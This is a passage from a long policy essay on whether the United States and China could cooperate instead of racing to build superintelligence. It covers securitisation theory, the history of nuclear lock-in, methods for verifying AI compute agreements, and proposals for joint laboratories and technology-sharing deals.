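The same person can also emphasise different claims at different times. Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, points out in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). By 2025, as head of Anthropic, Amodei supported export controls and wanted democracies to win. He has also written a 19,000-word warning about the dangers of AI, which Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism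 Are a Deadly Combination* treats as grounds for international cooperation. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that Anthropic was considering a pause.

Triolo thinks policy on computing power shifted in a similar way. Researchers who worried about AI safety first proposed controlling access to powerful chips to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 the focus moved to China, and in October 2022 the United States restricted chip exports there. Triolo, who opposes the controls, also traces them to a separate belief in Washington that the United States should exploit its hold on key technologies. Fear of AI may have given that policy a new justification without being its main cause.

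### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Political scientists call an issue securitised when someone with authority presents it as a matter of survival and the audience accepts that this justifies extraordinary measures. Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, gives an example in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). Governments don't treat pollution as an attack, so if pollution from a power plant killed ten people a year in a neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile killed five people there, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

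Securitisation usually means treating an issue as a threat to a state, while macrosecuritisation means treating it as a threat to something larger, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. A government that thinks ASI threatens the nation will see China as the enemy and try to beat it. A government that thinks ASI threatens humanity will see the AI itself as the enemy and China as a possible ally.

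Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner takes the national view, despite his warnings about loss of control. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times. Three of those uses refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. Word counts are crude evidence, since anyone trying to persuade American officials will talk about national security. But Aschenbrenner also says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing an AI system that can do AI research.

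The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so often fail to protect humanity from shared dangers. His dissertation examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. According to its abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, macrosecuritisation (treating a danger as a threat to all humanity) fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared threat. Whether this happens depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe about the threat.

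The record includes some successes. Futerman lists ten cases that Sears considered, including climate change, biodiversity loss and the attempt to ban nuclear weapons. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons at least partly succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some of these during the Cold War, so rivals can sometimes reach agreement despite deep suspicion. One side may still cheat, however. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

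Sears's theory is hard to test because rivals nearly always talk about national security, whether or not they go on to cooperate. When cooperation fails, it is easy to find nationalist speeches to blame.

How much the winner stood to gain may explain the same cases better. No country could gain a military advantage by destroying the ozone layer, and many military planners doubted that biological weapons were useful. But the atomic bomb offered enormous power to whoever had it. Great powers may therefore have cooperated most easily where the gain from winning, W, was low. If so, describing ASI as a threat to humanity will do little to encourage cooperation while governments expect the winner to gain so much.

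### How nuclear weapons became permanent

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to examine why nuclear weapons exist and why states have kept them. In a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall writes that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. But Harry Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for such measures, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered them.

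By the time most people recognised the danger of nuclear weapons, countries had come to depend on them and would have found it hard to give them up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can most easily change course on a new technology before they understand its effects, and find it difficult once they do.

Nuclear deterrence also appeals to each generation because it seems to make major wars rarer, even though it would make the next one far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, and might reasonably accept it. Over a century, the risk is about 63%. Each leader enjoys most of the benefits and passes much of the risk to people not yet born.

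Surveys suggest that ordinary people also put the problem off. Many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war could well kill them, but few named it as one of their country's biggest problems. Research in the 1980s found that people saw nuclear war as a distant danger they could do nothing about.

This history suggests that cooperation can fail through too little fear as well as too much. If governments start to fear ASI only after their armies and economies depend on advanced AI, they may want to stop and find that they can't. Rendall is less sure that AI will follow this pattern, because people might align ASI once and then be safe, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist. But alignment might be a long process that can be reversed, more like curing all diseases than curing one. Each advance could then seem worth the risk, even if continuing to advance was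 likely to end in disaster.

### Who tells the story of a race

Domestic groups matter in Sears's theory because they influence which threat a country fears. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that American companies and officials have created most of the fear that China is racing to ASI. In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the part that technology companies played.

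Lu describes their findings in the article for Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

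In January 2025 Wang told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022. Later in 2025 he co-wrote the warning about "Better dead than Red". He may have believed both messages, but the advertisement encouraged the attitude he later warned about.

The claim that China is racing to build AGI could be true even if it is useful to companies, so China's own behaviour is better evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the government wanted AI mainly for economic growth. They concluded that American companies were racing each other rather than China.

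Lu adds that AI+, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a tool for many industries than a system that rivals human intelligence.

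The evidence on the other side has grown. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also say they want to build AGI. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for AGI. Brakel mentions that Zhu Songchun, director of a state-backed AGI programme, and science minister Yin Hejun opposed restraint in 2024.

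Lu replies that Chinese companies spend far less than American ones and that the wording of the five-year plan is cautious. Lu is probably right about spending overall, since American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. But one of Lu's comparisons, between the roughly $2 billion Zhipu raised and Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, leaves out Alibaba's much larger plan.

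Some Chinese companies are trying to build ASI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to do so. An American official could answer that a secret programme would leave little public evidence. It is therefore better to check for the computing power that a large programme needs, which is harder to hide than a policy.

Talk of an arms race could also bring one about. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that such talk can narrow the choices governments think they have. Lu describes an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the United States published a plan whose opening line described a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One participant's complaint suggests how American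 talk of racing could weaken the people in Beijing most likely to support restraint, though it doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

### What experts and the public say they fear

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), an early review, collected public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders in China and the United States. It found that experts in both countries worried about losing control of AI. Scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards body had told companies to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. US Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

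Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their review shows that such views existed in both countries but not how common they were. They also looked only at public statements, which may differ from what officials say in private.

Their examples also show that shared fears need not lead the two countries to cooperate. The same Chinese standards body listed content that encourages overthrowing the socialist system among the main security risks of AI. An American bill called for common AI standards with "like-minded countries", while China's government wanted equal access to the technology and a United Nations institution to govern it. So an American official and a Chinese official could both support AI safety and international cooperation while wanting very different things.

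Newer evidence comes mostly from polls of Americans. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this. In that poll, from May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, which is better evidence of general concern than of support for a ban. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and two members of Roussel's team are affiliated with it, so an independent poll on the same question would be more convincing.

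A government can learn more about C than about W from the polls. People who want to wait until superintelligence is safe might change their minds if they thought China would not wait. They might also care about the danger without letting it affect their votes, as Rendall describes with nuclear war. A poll of Americans also doesn't measure what people in China would accept.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be harmful. They cite open letters from experts, the 2023 summit in Britain, Biden's executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries created. Most of these date from 2023 and 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so official concern can also decline.

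### Trump's change of tone in autumn 2026

President Trump's statements offer a small test of what happens when a leader starts to take the danger more seriously. In the foreword to his administration's July 2025 AI plan, he called "unquestioned and unchallenged" American technological dominance a national security imperative, as quoted in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* reports that on 14 September 2026 he dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote him from about the same time: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the model's terms, he was describing a high W and a C close to zero.

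Three weeks later, on 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

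Critics of joint development can point to the choice of Clayton, an intelligence director, to lead the task force. His agencies work in secret and watch foreign rivals, so the task force may treat ASI mainly as a contest with China. But those agencies would also have to help check compliance with any agreement, and putting them in charge does not show what they will recommend.

The order of events fits less well with the idea that taking the danger seriously breeds hostility. Trump already saw AI as a contest with China when he called the danger a hoax, so fear of losing control cannot explain his desire to win. As he began to acknowledge the danger, he became somewhat more open to limits. His view of what the winner would gain does not seem to have changed, which may be why he accepted guardrails only on a condition.

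Trump's condition makes American limits depend on America's position in the race, whereas a leader who wanted mutual restraint would make them depend on Chinese limits. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma could also set Trump's condition, since guardrails that barely weaken America's position are easy to accept. A few public remarks over ten weeks are not enough to show which kind of leader he is. A clearer sign would be whether he accepted limits that slowed American companies in exchange for limits on Chinese ones that inspectors could check.

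## What rivals can show each other without giving too much away

A government can accept limits on its own AI companies without trusting its rival, if it can check that the rival keeps the same limits. Katzke and Futerman point out that verification, unlike a penalty for cheating, does not change the payoffs, so each side would still race if it learned that the other was racing. But verification makes each side more confident that the other is holding back, and in a trust dilemma that confidence is enough for both to hold back.

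Verification can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if it works quickly. In the earlier example, a state got 11 for racing alone, 10 if both sides held back and 1 if both raced. A state caught cheating early gets 1 instead of 11, because its rival starts racing too. If the chance of early detection is d, cheating is worth 11 − 10d on average, which is less than 10 if d is above 10%. But this assumes that inspectors find the secret programme while the rival can still catch up.

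Better inspection can make new agreements possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) gives the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became feasible partly because negotiators had new ways to check missiles.

### Why inspection can make a state less safe

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would prove that a state is obeying the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Real inspections fall short of this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arming costs them so much, because of a "transparency-security trade-off". As Katzke and Futerman summarise it, inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state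 being inspected.

Suppose inspectors have to see half of a country's military bases to be reasonably sure that it has no banned missiles, but showing a rival more than a third of them would expose the country to a surprise attack. Then no amount of inspection would be both sufficient for one side and safe for the other. The two governments might want an agreement and intend to keep it, and still be unable to make one.

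Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty did this. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own.

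The severity of the trade-off depends on two features of the technology, according to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose "dead zone" for arms control came up earlier. The first is whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the country's economy and armed forces. The more deeply it is built in, the more a close inspection gives away. Arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses are distinct and little else depends on it, and hardest when neither is true.

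### Whether an ASI project meets the two conditions

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but argue that an ASI project would pass them. It would need the largest data centres, which outsiders could tell apart from those used for most civilian AI. No economy would depend on ASI, because nobody would have built it yet. A state could also keep the computers that train ASI away from those that run its military AI, so that inspectors of the training computers would learn little about the military ones.

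The first part of this argument assumes a dedicated ASI project. It is weak when applied to today's general-purpose models, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train them and to run them for customers.

The second part is true of ASI itself but not of what inspectors would need to see, because the chips, engineers and existing models that could lead to ASI already do other work. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that an agreement might have to cover even those uses.

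In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman concede that their argument would be weaker if developers could spread training over many sites or train ASI with much less computing power. Harack and colleagues assume both that training can be spread across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to cover small sites as well as large ones, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do.

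Total computing use can rise while cheating becomes easier to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months for a decade, which makes the most advanced projects easier to see. But an agreement that bans a particular level of ability has to stop anyone from reaching it, and doing so takes less computing power as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years and 140 in six.

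Harack and colleagues still expect that, with a few years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres. Their approach checks the computations directly, so it does not require an ASI project to look different from other AI projects from the outside. Katzke and Futerman may therefore be right that verification is feasible, though not for the reason they give.

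### Finding the computers

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a state has to show both that its declared AI work obeys the rules and that it has no undeclared work, whether at hidden sites or in spare capacity at known ones. A state that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so even excellent inspections of declared data centres achieve little if it is easy to hide another.

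Satellites and energy monitoring help a state find a rival's hidden sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes looking for the shape and heat of data centres and chip factories, and for patterns of power use that suggest a large cluster of chips. A state can do this without its rival's permission, and it reveals little that the state's own intelligence agencies could not already learn.

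These methods are good at finding a campus the size of a town, but much worse at finding a few thousand chips in an old factory. Five thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, might draw about 7 megawatts, which is not unusual for heavy industry. Satellite images also cannot show what a data centre is computing, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger checks.

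Chip records can help locate smaller computing sites. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Investigators can use factory records to trace each chip to its buyer. If the records are complete, they show how much computing power each country has and roughly where it is, though not how anyone uses it.

The records for China are far from complete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what investigators missed.

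This is evidence about how well chip records work when buyers are evading American export controls. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could help find the smuggled chips, and it would probably do much better than American investigators, but it would also have a reason to leave some out.

### Finding out what the computers do

On-site inspectors can count chips, examine how they are connected and interview staff. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for precedents in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to weapons.

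Announced visits give cheats time to prepare. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, the technology analyst Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information into chip smugglers. When the smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other equipment. Surprise visits and tests of the chips themselves would make this harder.

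Even an honest count shows only that the chips are there. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can collect, but a computation leaves none unless something records it. Harack and colleagues propose a way to make such a record without handing over the data:

1. A security feature in the chips, or a device on the network cables, turns each batch of data into a short code. The code does not reveal the data, but changing the data later would produce a different code.
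2. The inspected state keeps the data and gives its rival only the codes.
3. The rival picks some codes and asks to check them. The inspected state loads the matching data into a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and neither can read.
4. Software in the neutral data centre confirms that the data match the codes, tests whether the computation obeyed the rules, and reports only the result.

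*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a version in which the two sides need not trust the same chips. Both it and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* rely on random samples to keep the cost down. Sampling is much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If the rival checks one record in 10,000, a forbidden training run that produced 50,000 records would have a 99% chance of being caught, while one that produced 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance.

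Such a system would ease the trade-off for models and data, since the rival would never see them. It would help less with the data centres themselves, because someone would still have to install the devices and check them for tampering. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its hardware and security.

The technology is also not ready. Some advanced chips already have suitable security features, but Harack and colleagues think new ones would take years to design and spread. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not be sure that a security feature had no hidden purpose. Separate devices might take only months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that cheats could get around both chip features and separate devices until engineers solve a long list of problems. In 2026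 Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot that reruns computations to check them. The pilot covered one rack of chips, while a large data centre has thousands.

Whistleblowers need no new technology, and they can reveal things that no sensor would, such as a secret site or an order to falsify records. Baker and colleagues consider reporting programmes simple and ready to use, but think their success would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting the cheating, a project with 300 people would have a 95% chance of exposure, while a project with 20 people would have an 18% chance. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know about such a project.

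Chinese engineers would probably also be less likely to inform on a state programme, because they would face much harsher punishment than most American engineers. China might therefore learn more from whistleblowers than the United States would. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should rely mainly on staff, but they think interviews and reports could start quickly and provide a separate check on the technical evidence.

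None of these methods can show that the rules themselves are good. Inspectors might prove that a state trained no model above a certain size, but Baker and colleagues point out that deciding which technical limits would prevent the dangers is a separate, unsolved problem.

### What Plan A assumes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how a US–China agreement based on these methods might work. The project's forecasters call the scenario "Plan A" because they recommend it rather than predict it. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

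According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. Companies in both countries continue to develop their own models, so the plan is more a system of limits and inspections than a joint project.

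Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to ordinary food regulation.

Plan A is meant to work even if each side cheats as much as it can, so its assumptions about hidden chips are especially important. It assumes that investigators can find 98.5% of existing chips. On Epoch AI's median figures, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so investigators could miss only about 30,000. To reach 98.5%, they would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips even if they found every legal one. Chips smuggled by 2025 will be a smaller share of a larger total by the late 2020s, but smuggling may continue, and 98.5% looks optimistic to me.

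The plan needs the remaining 1.5% of chips to stay harmless only until the two countries have used their monitored AI systems to work out how to align more capable ones. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which should be enough time. But some readers of its announcement objected that a much more efficient learning algorithm would undermine checks based on computing power. It could also make those 30,000 chips dangerous much sooner. Astral Codex Ten agrees that this kind of deal will eventually become impossible, once university-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI.

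Plan A also assumes that the monitoring technology will be ready in one to two years. That is sooner than the few years Harack and colleagues expected in 2025, though a year of work has passed since then. Scott Alexander, who reports the estimate on Astral Codex Ten, contributed to Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, so he is not a neutral source.

The plan handles the transparency-security trade-off mostly by accepting more transparency. Each government could see what the other's AI companies were doing. A government that feared losing its lead would find this much harder to accept than a system that reported only whether a computation obeyed the rules. China might accept such openness more readily because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

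### Which safety research rivals could share

Rivals could start by collaborating on some AI safety research, a smaller step than an inspection regime. Bucknall and colleagues judge possible topics by four risks: joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

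Bucknall and colleagues find verification research relatively suitable for cooperation between rivals. Methods for confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, need not make the system more capable. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool it helped design. But designing hardware checks can require detailed knowledge of a country's chips, and a partner might build in a way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. In 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

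The other relatively safe topic is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for deciding when a model is too risky to release. These mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. The danger is that governments and companies can push for standards that favour their own industries.

Evaluations, or tests of what an AI system can do, are riskier to share. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use may also make it more useful. For example, asking models to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built the idea into reasoning models. Tests of cyberattacks can also reveal what a country knows about its own weaknesses, and a good test of a dangerous ability lets a rival measure its own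 progress towards that ability. Sharing work on false or biased answers, or on making tests more reliable in general, is less risky.

The two countries say they want some of the same things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk they tracked except privacy. Transparency to users was among the areas of strong overlap. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American sources was Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

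It is less clear that joint research would reduce suspicion between governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China became the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Washington still tightened its chip controls over the following years. Joint university research may be too far from the secret programmes that worry governments to reassure them, though relations might have been worse without it.

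Shared infrastructure is the other area that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. Software for running tests is fairly harmless, but a shared cluster of chips for safety research could also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it. But Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as among the easiest to verify, because a shared institution can show its members how it uses what they contribute. Both judgements can be right, because members may be able to see everything that happens on the shared cluster and still not know what a partner does at home with what it has learned there.

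## Joint ventures with competitors

If American and Chinese engineers train a model together, each government learns from its own engineers how capable the model is, what precautions the team takes and when the next model is due. An inspector would have to ask for this information. Each government also shares in the gains, so it has less reason to fear the project's success. And neither has to worry that the other will surprise it with a finished ASI, as long as the shared project builds one first.

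That last condition is hard to guarantee because staff in a joint laboratory cannot see what their partner does elsewhere. The main proposals differ most in how they deal with programmes outside the venture.

### A merged American and Chinese laboratory

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want the United States and China to merge two of their best AI companies. They began to make the case in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March 2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models. They set out the plan a month later in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*.

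Goldstein and Salib think disarmament suits AI less well than it suits nuclear weapons. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up the most capable AI also gives up the cures and economic growth it might bring. A model is also software, so the leading country can give its rival a copy at almost no cost, and then neither has an advantage. But a country could share one model and secretly keep a better one. They argue that a joint laboratory would solve this if it were the best in the world, because each side would then know that nobody had a better model.

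One hypothetical joint venture is OpenSeek, a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would offer the highest pay in the field, and the American and Chinese governments would put their AI spending into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally, since a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model.

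The United States would give up the most under the equal split, because it would have to end its chip controls and lose its lead in computing power. Also, if each government holds its own copy of the model, it can keep training that copy in secret. American officials might know the base model thoroughly but know nothing about what the Chinese military had done with its copy.

Goldstein and Salib do not say how the partners would vote, who would keep the weights of the base model, or what other countries would get. They also do not propose closing other laboratories, so Google, Anthropic and Alibaba could continue their own work. OpenSeek would stay ahead of them only if both governments gave it their best people and most of their chips, and each would have to trust the other to do so.

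Current diplomacy is far from this. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries limit their new dialogue on AI to a modest exchange of technical practices and keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. OpenSeek would require agreement on both.

### One project and a ban on all others

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning outside programmes, so that the consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. It suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run, which would be lowered as algorithms improved. Members would keep track of advanced chips, refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, and order cloud companies to block training runs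 above the limit.

The United States and China could lead the project, but any country could join. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, and members would share the benefits equitably.

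A ban on large training runs outside the shared project makes cheating easier to recognise. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that under an international monopoly, inspectors would not have to work out whether a state's large training run was permitted, because any such run outside the project would be a breach.

Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule and leave political feasibility aside. They accept that opening the laboratory to every member would make it harder to secure. As a compromise, they propose that many countries join the ban and far fewer take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own programmes without having anyone inside the remaining one, so they would have to rely on what the countries doing the research told them.

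A later version of the proposal, *Taking control* (2023), also makes the consortium responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. The consortium would then both control the most powerful AI and police everyone else. A government that doubted its influence over the consortium would have good reason to fear it.

### Buying shares in a rival's company

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made an early case for collaboration, but he has since proposed a model closer to ordinary business. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments that are rivals of the host country. The version it describes most fully has a single American company, in which investors from any one country can own up to perhaps 20%.

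The company could issue shares with different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders might receive some of the Class C shares.

This could leave a rival with a large share of the profits and almost no control. Suppose the company has 99 Class A shares and one Class C share, and Chinese investors own 20 of the Class A shares. They would receive 20% of the profits but have only 20 of the 1,099 votes, or 1.8%. The company would also remain subject to American law, so the US government could stop it from selling its best systems to China.

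Bostrom concedes that China would probably keep its own programme, even if it had invested heavily in the American company and trusted the United States to respect its property. But he argues that China would have an even stronger reason to keep it if the American project were a secret government programme or a privately held company. The option to buy shares might make China's programme a little smaller or less urgent. He thinks the prospect of sharing in the company's success might even persuade rivals to step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race risked disaster.

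The main advantage of a joint venture is that it could start soon. It uses existing company law, needs little public money and resembles the present situation, in which foreigners can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. But the United States reviews foreign investment in sensitive industries and can block even a significant minority stake, so it would have to relax its rules for the investors it trusts least.

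### Technology in return for restraint

Two rivals can also share technology without running a laboratory together. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a deal in which the leading country gives some of its discoveries to the one behind, which in return stays out of the race. They named the idea after the IAEA, whose inspections come with help for civilian nuclear programmes. Emery-Xu and colleagues include a similar exchange in the arrangement they consider most feasible, in which a few powers keep the technology and others get access to its benefits.

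The model has a leader and a laggard, and works as follows:

1. In each period, either country can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both countries.
2. Each discovery brings ordinary economic benefits, and a country gains more from a discovery that its rival lacks.
3. Each discovery at the frontier has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period and the loser suffers.
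4. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
5. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends and both race.

Whether this works can depend on the size of the gap. In Stafford and Trager's main example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The second column below gives the laggard's chance of winning if both countries race to the end, calculated from those numbers.

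| Leader's advantage | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard accepts the deal | Leader accepts the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind would rather keep racing than make a deal, and a leader that is three ahead isn't worried enough about losing to share anything. The leader therefore shares only when the gap is in between, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". This occurs when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, but not so valuable that the leader refuses to share it.

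Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses the deal however far behind the laggard is, because it no longer fears a race enough to accept. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a wide gap is no obstacle, because a laggard far enough behind gives up with or without a deal.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology would work. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the money. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

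The deal can survive without inspections. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, secret research is not worth the expense.

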